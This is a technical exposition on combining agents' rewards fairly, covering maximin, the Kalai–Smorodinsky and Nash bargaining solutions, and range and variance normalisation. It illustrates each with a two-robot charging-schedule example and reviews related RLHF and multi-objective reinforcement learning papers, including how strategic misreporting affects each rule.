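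A planner can make extreme deflation backfire by giving the better-off agent a little weight, but this brings back the incentive to inflate, because a large enough multiplier offsets any positive weight, however small. Endriss describes ordered weighted averages, which sort the utilities from lowest to highest and give a weight to each position. A related measure, the generalized Gini function, appears in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, with weights that never increase from the worst-off agent to the best-off. With a weight of 1 on the lower utility and 0.01 on the higher, honest reports still lead to S2. A gets S1 if it divides its utilities by 10, but S3 if it divides them by 1,000. Multiplying them by 10 also leads to S3, but multiplying them by 200 leads to S1.

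### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a bargaining solution that removes both the unit and the zero point. It divides each agent's gain over the fallback by the largest gain the agent could get from any outcome that leaves nobody below the fallback:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - d_i}{u_i^{\max} - d_i}.$$

The solution then makes these shares equal and as large as possible. When there are only a few possible outcomes, none may give exactly equal shares, so the natural version picks the outcome with the largest minimum share. A's largest gain is 10 and B's is 9.

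| Schedule | Share of A | Share of B | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| S2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| S3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| S4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S2 wins with a smallest share of 0.6. If A multiplies its utilities by ten or a tenth, the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. If A adds a constant to its utilities, that also cancels, provided A adds it to the fallback too.

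A can still win by burying the compromise, which means reporting a falsely low reward for it. If A reports 10, 0, 0 and 0, its share under S2 falls to 0, and S1 wins with a smallest share of 1/9. A milder report of 10, 1.1, 1 and 0 also makes S1 win, and it keeps A's true ranking. A's share under S2 is then exactly 0.11, just below B's 1/9 under S1. Unlike a change of scale, this report misstates A's preferences over gambles. It places S2 11% of the way from S4 to S1, when the true figure is 60%, so an auditor who watches A choose between gambles could detect the lie.

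A gains less from lying if the agents may agree on a lottery over schedules, as the original theory allows. Honest reports would then lead to S1 with a probability of about 7% and to S2 otherwise, which gives each robot 63% of its largest gain and A an expected utility of 6.28. The crude report of 10, 0, 0 and 0 would lead to a lottery between S1 and S3 that is worth only 5.76 to A. A milder lie of 10, 3.8, 0 and 0 raises A's expected utility to about 6.98, but A has to know B's utilities fairly well to avoid exaggerating too much.

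Outcomes that have no chance of being selected also affect the shares. Suppose a fifth schedule would be worth 100 to A and nothing to B. A's shares under S1 and S2 drop to 0.1 and 0.06, and S1 now wins, even though the new schedule's smallest share is 0. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of gains, rules out such effects because it satisfies the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced that axiom with monotonicity, which requires that an agent whose opportunities improve should not end up worse off. They could defend the switch to S1 by arguing that A now gives up more when it accepts S2. That defence is reasonable if the fifth schedule is a real option, but the switch also gives A's owner a reason to add extravagant options to the list.

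*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites an experiment in which people preferred something closer to this solution than to Nash's, and adds that Nash's solution tends to react more strongly to a bargaining advantage. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) offers the justification that each side wants to keep its relative concession small, and that repeated bargaining can, under suitable conditions, lead to equal concessions. It also objects that equal shares can waste large gains. If one agent can gain only when the others gain nothing, everyone has to settle for the fallback.

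With three or more agents, insisting on equal shares can violate Pareto optimality. In an example from Goel and Krishnaswamy, the solution selects shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 although 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 is available. Applying leximin to the shares avoids this, and with two agents and lotteries the two solutions coincide. Goel and Krishnaswamy also construct a game of offers and counter-offers that leads to the leximin outcome without the agents telling the planner their utilities. However, the agents must know one another's utilities, and each agent's favourite outcome must leave the others with only their fallback. The charging station example doesn't meet the second condition, because B still gets 1 under S1.

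### Why protect the worst-off?

Defenders of maximin object that a sum lets many small benefits outweigh a severe loss to one agent, even though the higher total does not help that agent. Rawls imagined people who choose the rules of their society without knowing which place in it they will have. He argued that they would make the worst place as good as possible, because they would have no basis for estimating the odds and some places might be intolerable. Harsanyi replied that they should treat every place as equally likely, which leads to maximising average utility.

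Rawls applied his principle to what he called primary goods, such as income, rights and opportunities, rather than to utilities, so he had an answer to the question of scale. A planner could similarly measure how well off each agent is by its hours at the charger or units of battery charge. Agent A could not change these quantities by rewriting its reward function, although it could let its battery run down to appear needy.

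### Learning from groups that disagree

Maximin has entered the training of language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to earn a high predicted reward without straying too far from its original behaviour. If the people disagree, a single reward model averages their preferences and favours the larger group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, therefore fit a separate reward model for each group. A program sorts people into groups by alternately assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting the models. At every training step it finds the group $u$ with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model $\pi$ to raise it. In simplified form the objective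 is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the last term is the penalty for moving away from the original model.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the annotators and judging the answers. In three pairs of groups, the method's answers beat the original model's in 56% to 60% of comparisons when judged by the second group's preferences. A single reward model trained on data with ten times as many people from the first group as from the second reached 45% to 46%. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the method seems to have learned from an even mix of the groups. A single reward model trained on evenly mixed data reached 52% to 54%, which leaves an advantage of between 2 and 8 points on a test of only 50 prompts.

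The training procedure does not rescale the groups' rewards. Each reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with the same assumed noise, so a group that answers less consistently gets smaller differences between its rewards. The zero point is even less certain, because adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would leave every predicted choice unchanged. But that shift could change which group has the lowest reward, and therefore whose preferences the model learns.

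In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) prove for their version of the model that the group with the lowest reward is the one with the highest entropy, meaning that its reward function spreads probability most evenly over the possible answers. A group with weak preferences is therefore treated as badly off. This suggests that annotators could deflate their reward scale by answering some comparisons at random. A group that prefers one answer 95% of the time has a reward gap of 2.9, but if its members answer half of their comparisons at random, the rate falls to 72.5% and the gap to about 1. The group still appears to prefer the same answer, but the program is now more likely to treat it as worst-off. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof.

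Mukherjee and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the inaccuracy of a separate reward model for a tiny group. When they repeated a small experiment from the 2024 paper, the method served the minority poorly unless the minority supplied about 20% of the data. Their alternative learns a set of traits from everyone's data and describes each group by its weights on these traits, which improved win rates by up to 20%. Because each group's weights must add up to 1, no group can shrink its whole reward function by reducing its weights. A group can still end up with small rewards by favouring traits that have small effects.

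Other researchers have questioned focusing only on the minimum. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min training as the limiting case of a family of aggregation rules, and *MPO* (2025) criticises the instability and cost of training with several reward models. *APPA* (2026) replaces the minimum with weights that adapt to each group's past rewards. It reports up to 28% better results for the worst-off group than with averaging, and better overall results than with the minimum in most cases. These weights still require the groups' rewards to be comparable. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) warns that many methods assume this, and that careless normalisation can give extra weight to groups with more variable rewards. Developers can put rewards on a common scale using each reward's minimum and maximum, but *Which Preferences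 to Train On?* (2026) points out that they must know this range in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between RLHF and social choice as not yet settled practice.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare each group with itself. They divide the average utility that the group would get from its own best fixed mix of answers by the average it actually gets, and call the result distortion. Multiplying a group's utilities by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, much as it leaves the Kalai–Smorodinsky shares unchanged. Their algorithm limits the distortion for every group at once, and with enough data the limit approaches

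$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{e^\beta + 1}{e^\beta - 1},$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose. The limit is about 1.08 at $\beta = 1$ and about 5 at $\beta = 10$, because very consistent choices reveal the order of the answers and almost nothing about the strength of the preference. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignores groups.

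The proof assumes a common scale, with everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and everyone's choices equally noisy. The algorithm also has an advantage over the planner at the charging station, because it can give different answers to different groups, while A and B have to share one schedule.

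## Nash social welfare: safe from rescaling, exposed at the zero point

Under the sum a robot gains by inflating its utilities, and under the minimum it gains by deflating them. Under Nash social welfare neither has any effect. If A multiplies all its utilities by a positive number $k$, the utility of its fallback changes by the same factor, and the product of gains for any outcome becomes

$$(k u_A - k d_A)(u_B - d_B) = k\,(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B).$$

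Every product is $k$ times as large as before, so the ranking stays the same. With $k = 10$ the products for S1, S2 and S3 are 100, 360 and 90, and with $k = 0.01$ they are 0.1, 0.36 and 0.09. A constant that A adds to all its utilities, including the fallback, cancels when the fallback utility is subtracted. Unintentional scaling errors don't change the ranking either, so the planner who estimated B's utilities at half their true size from B's noisy choices would still have picked S2.

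The product compares proportions, so it needs no common unit, but real differences in what is at stake also have no effect on it. If A carries blood samples and B carries office post, the product gives the same answer as if both carried post. A planner who knows that A's work matters more has to account for that separately, for instance by raising A's gain to a higher power, as the irrigation planner did with water rights.

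### Nash's four axioms

Nash arrived at the product in 1950 by asking how two agents should settle a bargaining problem. He allowed them to agree on lotteries over outcomes, so that any average of two attainable utility pairs is also attainable. A rule for choosing one pair should, he proposed, meet four conditions:

1. **Invariance.** Replacing an agent's utility $u$ with $au + b$, where $a$ is positive, does not change which outcome the rule picks.
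2. **Pareto optimality.** The rule always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome.
3. **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same after the two agents trade places, both receive the same utility.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some outcomes drop out, but the chosen one and the fallback remain, the choice stays the same.

Only the rule that maximises the product of gains meets all four axioms, and the charging station example shows why. Invariance lets us divide both robots' utilities by 6, which turns S1, S2 and S3 into (1.67, 0.17), (1, 1) and (0.17, 1.5), and leaves S4 at (0, 0). The sums are 1.83 for S1, 2 for S2 and 1.67 for S3, so no schedule or lottery over schedules has a total above 2. Suppose a larger problem has the same fallback but lets the robots have any two non-negative numbers that add up to 2 or less. That problem is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality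 require the choice (1, 1). The robots' actual options all lie within the larger problem and include (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom (1, 1) is still the choice. Multiplying by 6 to return to the original scale gives S2.

The general proof divides each agent's gains by its gain at the outcome with the largest product. It also shows how Nash's rule fits with Harsanyi's theorem, which requires a weighted sum but does not specify the weights. S2 has the highest weighted sum when each robot's weight is one divided by its gain under S2, or 1/6. If A inflates its utilities tenfold, its weight falls to 1/60, which cancels the inflation. Unlike Harsanyi's group, a group that follows Nash's rule does not apply one fixed set of weights to every decision, because its weights depend on the available outcomes.

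### Independence of scales and independence of zeros

Nash's proof relies on lotteries, but a different result leads to the same formula for a plain list of schedules. Endriss sets out two axioms for ranking lists of utilities. Zero independence means that adding a number to an agent's utility in two lists never changes their order, even if the number differs from agent to agent. Scale independence requires the same for multiplying by positive numbers, but only where all utilities are positive.

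Among rankings that meet four conditions and some mild technical assumptions, only the utilitarian sum is zero independent and only the Nash product is scale independent. Two of the conditions are anonymity and separability, defined earlier. The third, unanimity, requires one list to rank at least as high as another if every agent is at least as well off under it, and strictly higher if every agent is better off. The fourth, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that moving utility from a better-off agent to a worse-off one never lowers a list's rank, provided the total stays the same and the gap between the two agents shrinks.

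The pairs (9, 4) and (6, 6) both have a product of 36. Multiplying the second agent's utility by 1.5 turns them into (9, 6) and (6, 9). These are mirror images, so by anonymity they must tie, and by scale independence the original pairs must tie too. Any two pairs with equal products tie for the same reason, and unanimity then ranks a pair with a larger product above a pair with a smaller one. (For two agents, this argument does not use separability or the Pigou–Dalton principle.) The proof for the sum in the section on comparability uses the same steps, with subtraction in place of multiplication. The proofs match because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so ranking by the product of utilities is the same as ranking by the sum of their logarithms.

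Maximizing the sum of rewards requires a common unit across agents but not a common zero. A planner who maximizes the product instead can measure each agent's reward in a different unit, but has to justify the zero point chosen for each agent.

### A better fallback, real or claimed

Suppose A's owner falsely tells the planner that, without an agreement, A could use a charger next door, which would be worth 5.5 to A. A's gain under S1 then falls from 10 to 4.5 and its gain under S2 from 6 to 0.5. The products become 4.5 and 3, so S1 wins. S3 drops out because it would leave A below the claimed fallback.

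| Fallback A claims | Product for S1 | Product for S2 | Product for S3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 36 | 9 | S2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | excluded | S2 |
| 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | excluded | S1 and S2 tie |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 | excluded | S1 |
| 7 | 3 | excluded | excluded | S1 |
| 11 | excluded | excluded | excluded | no agreement |

Subtracting the same amount from both of A's gains reduces its gain under S2 by a larger proportion, because that gain is smaller. A therefore appears to gain little from S2, and the product gives more weight to agents whose gains appear small.

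B can do the same by claiming more than 5.4, which makes S3 win if A is honest. Unlike the race to inflate under the sum, this contest has several equilibria. If A claims 7, B can do no better than accept S1, and if B claims 7, A can do no better than accept S3. If both claim 5.5, S2 is the only schedule that satisfies both, and neither gains by changing its claim. A would lose by claiming honestly, because S3 would then beat S2 by 3.5 to 3. If both claim 7, no schedule is acceptable to both, and each gets its true fallback of 0. Nash studied a similar contest in 1953, in which each side names a demand and both get only their fallbacks if the demands are incompatible.

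A false fallback is easier to expose than a change of scale, because someone can check whether the charger next door exists. Claiming this fallback also implies that A considers no agreement almost as good as S2, which A's choices between gambles would contradict.

A true claim has the same effect, but it is harder to object to, because if the other charger exists, A gives up something real by agreeing to share. But an agent can also benefit under the product rule from being able to hurt the other side. Say A can jam B's battery port if the talks fail, which would lower B's reward by 7 and leave A's unchanged. B's fallback is now −7, its gains under S1, S2 and S3 are 8, 13 and 16, and the products are 80, 78 and 16, so S1 wins. The threat raises B's gain under S1 eightfold and its gain under S2 only about twofold, so S1 no longer looks so bad for B. A never has to carry out the threat, because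 the robots reach an agreement. A threat that would also hurt A can work as well. If jamming would lower A's reward by 1 and B's by 8, S1 beats S2 by 99 to 98.

An owner therefore has a reason to build a robot that can do damage. A planner can remove the reward for threatening by choosing a fallback that ignores threats, such as what each robot would get if it did its own work with no prospect of a deal. But the choice of schedule then depends on a judgement about what that work would have been.

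### Misreported curvature

The product is also sensitive to curvature, meaning how quickly an agent's utility levels off as it gets more. Let the robots divide one unit of charging time, of which A receives the share $x$ and B the rest, with nothing for either if they disagree. A reports the utility $x^a$ and B reports $(1-x)^b$. The logarithm of the product is

$$a \log x + b \log(1 - x),$$

and it is highest where $a/x = b/(1-x)$, so A receives

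$$x = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Multiplying $x^a$ by a thousand adds a constant to the logarithm, so it doesn't change how the time is divided. But the exponent works exactly like a weight. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, A gets a third of the time.

An exponent of 0.5 makes A cautious as well as quickly satisfied. It would be indifferent between a quarter of the unit for certain and a coin toss for all of it. Nash's rule gives less to the more cautious agent, so A gains by pretending to be less cautious. If it reports $a = 1$, it gets half of the unit.

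Crawford and Varian (1979) showed in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* that when two agents divide a single good under Nash's rule, each does best to report the least curved utility function allowed, whatever the other reports. If that function is a straight line, they split the good equally.

The slope of the logarithm of the Nash product is $u_A'(x)/u_A(x)$ minus the matching term for B. The larger A's term is at each $x$, the further the peak moves in A's favour. A utility function that starts at zero and never gets steeper has a slope of at most $u_A(x)/x$, so A's term is at most $1/x$. A straight line reaches this limit at every $x$, so both agents report straight lines, and the split does not depend on how curved their true utilities are.

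The result requires that the utility functions agents may report be concave, meaning that they never get steeper. Without this limit, A could report $x^{10}$ and receive 10/11 of the time, B could reply with $(1-x)^{100}$, and the two could keep escalating forever. In simple cases, allowing lotteries can replace the limit. If A reports $x^{10}$ and B reports a straight line, tossing a coin for the whole unit gives a product of expected reported utilities of 0.25, compared with 0.035 for the best fixed division. The planner therefore tosses the coin, and A gets half the time on average, no more than if it had honestly reported a straight line.

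The agents must also be unable to misstate the fallback. If A reports a linear utility but claims it could get half the unit elsewhere, the planner maximises $(x - 0.5)(1 - x)$ and gives A three quarters. There must also be only one good, so that everyone knows each agent wants more of it. With several goods, an agent can also lie about which it prefers. Sobel (1981) analyses this wider game in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, again with increasing and concave reports.

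In the four-schedule example, A can report a false curvature that understates the value of the compromise, S2. If A raises its utilities to the fourth power, it reports 10,000, 1,296, 1 and 0. S2 then appears to lie 13% of the way from S4 to S1 instead of 60%, and S1 wins with a Nash product of 10,000 to S2's 7,776. If the planner may choose lotteries, the same report leads to a gamble between S1 and S3 that is worth about 6.06 to A, barely more than the 6 it gets by reporting honestly. A better-chosen report of 10, 3.8, 0 and 0 is worth about 7.17. That report gave A about 6.98 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so Nash's rule is slightly easier to exploit in this example.

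### Zero and negative rewards

Reward functions often contain penalties, so a robot that bumps into things may have a negative return even when it does its job. The Nash product has no sensible value when an agent's return is negative. If every available outcome leaves at least one agent with no gain and none with a loss, the product is always zero and all the outcomes tie.

Measuring gains over a well-chosen fallback solves much of this, because nobody would agree to an outcome below it. Many programs have no fallback to measure from, though, and add a positive constant $c$ to every utility before multiplying. For two agents,

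$$(u_A + c)(u_B + c) = u_A u_B + c\,(u_A + u_B) + c^2.$$

The first term is the Nash product, the second is the utilitarian sum with a weight that grows with $c$, and the last is the same for every outcome. The constant $c$ therefore brings back the sum's dependence on scale.

With $c = 1$ and honest reports, S1, S2 and S3 score 22, 49 and 20. If A's utilities are a hundredth of their usual size, 0.1, 0.06, 0.01 and 0, the scores are 2.2, 7.42 and 10.1, and S3 wins. A then has little influence on the choice, because its factor stays close to 1 under every option. S3 overtakes S2 once A's utilities fall below about 9% of their original size, and an engineer who measures rewards in euros instead of cents reduces them to 1%. Inflating A's utilities cannot make S1 win at $c = 1$ as long as B's numbers stay the same, but it can at $c = 100$. Doubling them then gives S1 a score of 12,120 against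 11,872 for S2, and S1 would also win under the plain sum.

The effect of a constant depends on the size of the rewards it is added to. A constant of 1 hardly matters to returns in the thousands but dominates returns in the hundredths.

### The product in machine learning

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of the Nash product in reinforcement learning. A single agent serves several users, and every action gives each user a separate reward. The agent should maximise the expected Nash welfare of the users' returns. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean, which is the product of the $n$ returns raised to the power $1/n$.

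They calculate welfare within each run and then average over runs, instead of averaging the returns first, to rule out policies that are fair only on average.

The best policy can be found efficiently if the returns are averaged before they are combined, but combining them first makes the problem much harder. No efficient algorithm can then come arbitrarily close to the best policy in general, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P is not equal to NP. The proof turns a known hard problem, dividing indivisible items among people, into a decision process. The agent considers the items one at a time, and each action gives the current item to one person.

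The agent also needs to remember past rewards. Suppose chance gives one of $n$ users a reward of 1, and the agent then gives 1 to every user except one of its choice. It must skip the user who was already rewarded, or someone else will end up with nothing. If its policy depends only on the current state, the agent can only guess which user that is, and expected welfare is $1/n$. If the policy also uses past rewards, the agent can always achieve a welfare of 1.

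The algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, adapts a standard method that keeps a table of the future reward expected from each action in each state. In Welfare Q-learning, each entry is a list with one number per user. The agent adds these numbers to the rewards the users have already received and takes the action with the highest resulting welfare. Fan and colleagues prove that the table's values converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal.

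In two simulated grid worlds, the algorithm reached higher Nash welfare than three alternatives, including the best weighted sum that a search could find. In one of the worlds, an agent collected gold, gems and swords, and each type of resource counted as a separate user. With equal rewards, an agent trained on a weighted sum tended to neglect swords. When the researchers raised the reward for a sword to 50, it went after swords and ignored gems. The agent trained on Nash welfare gathered roughly the same mix at both reward scales.

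The program maximised $\sum_i \ln(R_i + \lambda)$, where $R_i$ is the accumulated reward of user $i$ and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that keeps the logarithm defined at zero. This is equivalent to maximising the product of the users' rewards after adding $\lambda$ to each. Returns grew large over each 10,000-step run, which probably explains why the constant did no visible harm. Fan and colleagues also considered only policies with non-negative accumulated rewards.

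Later methods, such as FairDICE in 2025 and the α-fair method for heterogeneous agents in 2026, include the product as a special case of a larger family. The α-fair method averages first, and the 2026 paper on inference-time alignment defends that order, so the disagreement with Fan and colleagues remains unresolved.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, applied the Nash product to learning from human comparisons. Their opening example has three answers and two equally large groups. The first group values the answers at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the second at 0, 1/2 and 1. If a developer pools the comparisons, the three answers look equally good, and the rewards for each answer also sum to 1. Keeping the groups separate and multiplying their rewards gives 0, 1/4 and 0, so the middle answer wins.

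The method estimates a reward function for each party from its comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula. It assumes that the parties differ only in how they weigh a few shared features, so data from one party help to estimate the other parties' reward functions. It then constructs a range around each estimate, containing reward functions that the data do not rule out. Finally, it picks the policy with the highest Nash welfare under the least favourable reward functions in those ranges, which keeps it from relying on estimates based on little data.

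With $n$ comparisons per party, $M$ parties, $d$ features in the full description of an answer and $r$ shared ones, the loss of welfare compared with the best deterministic policy is at most of the order

$$C^* \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The factor $C^*$ is smaller when the data cover the answers that the best policy would give. More parties help through the middle term, because they share the work of finding the common features. Zhong and colleagues prove the same rate for the sum and the minimum, so ease of learning is no reason to prefer one criterion over another.

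A later revision of the paper simulates 24 parties in three clusters of opinion. Half of the parties supply between 150 and 3,000 comparisons each, and the other half supply twice as many. The method lost less Nash welfare than separate estimates for each party, and much less than a single pooled reward model, which could not represent three conflicting clusters however much data it had. It also did better than the pooled model on the sum and the minimum. The simulated parties had exactly the shared structure that the method assumes, so real annotators would be a harder test.

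The zero point depends on a constant $C_0$ that the model adds to every reward to keep all values positive. This constant cancels in any comparison between two answers, so no amount of comparison data can determine it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a different $C_0$ may lead to a different policy and that their guarantees hold only for the value chosen.

The constant $C_0$ also weakens the protection against rescaling. If one party answers less consistently, its estimated rewards shrink but $C_0$ does not. Its value then stays close to $C_0$ under every policy and it loses influence, as A did when its utilities were a hundredth of their usual size. To guarantee positive values, $C_0$ must be larger than the furthest the rest of the reward could fall below zero, and the larger it is, the more the product behaves like the sum.

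The revision lists several follow-up papers. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) reduced the computation needed to train on such formulas. In 2026, Lee and colleagues extended the model from fixed parties to users whose preferences vary with context. Zhong and colleagues assume that nobody gives false feedback, and acknowledge that their method, like MaxMin-RLHF, is not guaranteed to be strategyproof.

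### Do people prefer the product?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose between compromises in cases where one compromise has the largest sum of benefits and another has the largest product. Participants in the United States imagined advising a health department on three proposals, each of which would benefit three equally large groups. In one scenario, a proposal saves the groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars per medical visit, and another saves each group 51 dollars. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, and the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

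When the product and the sum favored different proposals, people mostly chose the one favored by the product. Without charts, 116 of 216 answers matched the product, 37 matched the sum, and the rest chose the third proposal. With charts, between 145 and 165 of 216 answers matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. Even people who saw only a chart showing each proposal as an area, which corresponds to the sum, preferred the product's choice. The product also matched people's answers better than maximin or a sum with a penalty for inequality.

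The answers without charts deserve less trust, because when the sum and the product agreed on the best proposal, only 56 of 132 answers matched it, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. The sum and the product may also rarely disagree. In the main set of possible scenarios, where every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, they disagreed in 0.8% of cases, and in data from the Moral Machine, a large survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars, in 0.7%. But when benefits were drawn at random between 1 and 101, they disagreed in 17% of cases.

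Moore and colleagues gave every group the same unit, so the participants had no reason to care about independence of scale. They may have liked the product because it tends to choose balanced outcomes. The zero was also fixed, since all the numbers were improvements on the present and none was below 1. Some participants saw the benefits as extra years of life. If everyone can already expect 40 more years and the planner multiplies total remaining years instead of extra years, benefits of 1, 101 and 101 give a product of 815,121, while 51 for each group gives 753,571. The product is then higher for the lopsided proposal, which most people in the study rejected.

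## Putting rewards on a common scale before adding them

A planner who wants to add utilities rather than multiply gains can first rescale every robot's utilities by a common rule, called a normalisation. This removes the arbitrary unit and zero point from each robot's report, but the utilities still have no natural common unit.

### Range and variance

Range normalisation sets each agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1:

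$$\hat u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \min_y u_i(y)}{\max_y u_i(y) - \min_y u_i(y)}.$$

Economists call the sum of these numbers relative utilitarianism. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it from a set of axioms in 1999.

Variance normalisation measures each outcome by its distance from the agent's average:

$$z_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_x (u_i(x) - \mu_i)^2.$$

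Here $n$ is the number of outcomes, $\mu_i$ is the mean of agent $i$'s utilities and $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this method in 2013, as did William MacAskill in his 2014 thesis on moral uncertainty. Subtracting the mean changes every outcome's total by the same amount, so a planner who only wants the ranking can skip that step and just divide by $\sigma_i$. Across the four schedules, the standard deviation is about 4.02 for A and 3.67 for B.

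| Schedule | A by range | B by range | Sum by range | Sum after dividing by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 2.76 |
| S2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 3.12 |
| S3 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.70 |
| S4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods choose S2. If A multiplies its utilities by ten, its range and standard deviation also grow tenfold, so the last four columns don't change.

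The result is still a weighted sum of the original utilities. Range normalisation gives A a weight of 1/10 and B a weight of 1/9, so a unit of A's utility counts 0.9 times as much as a unit of B's. Dividing by the standard deviation instead gives a ratio of 0.91. S2 has the highest total whenever the ratio lies between 0.6 and 1.25, so a planner could use some other measures of spread and still choose S2.

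In 1970 Amartya Sen objected that range is not uniquely fair, since one could just as well set an agent's worst outcome to 0 and the sum of its utilities to 1. With a fixed number of outcomes, that amounts to equalising the distance from the worst outcome to the mean. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalise the distance from the mean to the best outcome instead. These two measures give ratios of 0.94 and 0.87, and S2 wins again under both.

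But both proposals give unequal weight to agents with mirror-image preferences. Suppose one agent values a single outcome at 1 and the other three at 0, while a second agent values that outcome at 0 and the other three at 1. The distance from mean to best is 0.75 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second, so Sepielli's measure gives the second agent three times the weight. Sen's gives the first agent three times the weight. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject both proposals for this reason in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

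### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has its own scale for how good a choice is, so the mathematical problem is the same as combining agents' rewards. They want theories that the person finds equally credible to have equal influence on the person's decisions, and they define equal influence in two ways.

The first is geometric. Treat a utility function over $n$ outcomes as a point in $n$-dimensional space, with one coordinate per outcome. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal, and has no influence on a sum. The further an agent lies from this line, the more say it has. The nearest point on the line has every coordinate equal to the agent's mean, so the distance is

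$$\sqrt{\sum_x (u_i(x) - \mu_i)^2} = \sqrt{n}\,\sigma_i.$$

That is about 8.05 for A and 7.35 for B. Making the distances equal means making the standard deviations equal, which is variance normalisation. This result depends on using Euclidean distance. If distance is instead the largest difference in any single coordinate, it equals half the range, and equal say requires range normalisation. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the result is a third method, based on the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues lean towards Euclidean distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they concede that this argument alone does not settle the choice.

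The second approach uses the idea of voting power. An agent with a tiny weight in a large group, whose other members could want anything, changes the group's choice between $x$ and $y$ only if the others are almost evenly split. The chance that they are split closely enough is proportional to $|u(x) - u(y)|$, so giving agents equal chances of being decisive would require equalizing their average difference in reward between outcomes. But an agent also gains more from a decisive vote when the difference is large. Its expected benefit is therefore proportional to $(u(x) - u(y))^2$, which averages twice the variance for two outcomes drawn at random. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider expected benefit the more natural measure, and they tentatively prefer equalizing variance because both approaches lead to it.

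They also object directly to range normalisation. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism on which the best possible world has ten billion happy lives and the worst has ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that forbids all lying. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. After range normalisation, the lie makes a difference equal to the entire range of the second theory, whereas saving her family makes a difference of less than a billionth of the utilitarian range. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in the ban is only one in a hundred million. Variance normalisation reduces the weight of all-or-nothing theories relative to theories that have a few extreme outcomes.

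One can reject the aim of equal say. If little is at stake according to a theory, perhaps that theory should have little influence, and it makes no sense to be fair to a theory. The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare. The aim is easier to defend for the charging station, because robots have owners and a planner can be unfair to those owners, but it still ignores real differences in what is at stake.

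### Burying the compromise

Normalisation stops A from gaining by inflating its reward scale, but A can still defeat the compromise by understating its reward for it, as it could under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If A reports 10, 0, 0 and 0 for S1, S2, S3 and S4, then S1 wins under both methods. The sums are 1.11, 0.67, 1.00 and 0 when rewards are divided by their range, and 2.58, 1.63, 2.45 and 0 when they are divided by their standard deviation.

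Under variance normalisation, this lie raises the standard deviation of A's report from 4.02 to 4.33, which reduces A's contribution to S1 from 2.49 to 2.31. But A's contribution to S2 falls from 1.49 to zero, as A intended. A milder lie also works. If A reports its other utilities honestly, it can get S1 chosen by reporting a utility for S2 below about 4.44 under range normalisation, or below about 4.67 under variance normalisation.

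B can do the same by reporting 0, 0, 9 and 0. The table lists the robots' true utilities, with A's first. The results are the same under both methods.

| | B honest | B buries S2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A honest** | S2: 6 and 6 | S3: 1 and 9 |
| **A buries S2** | S1: 10 and 1 | S1 and S3 tie: 5.5 and 5 on average |

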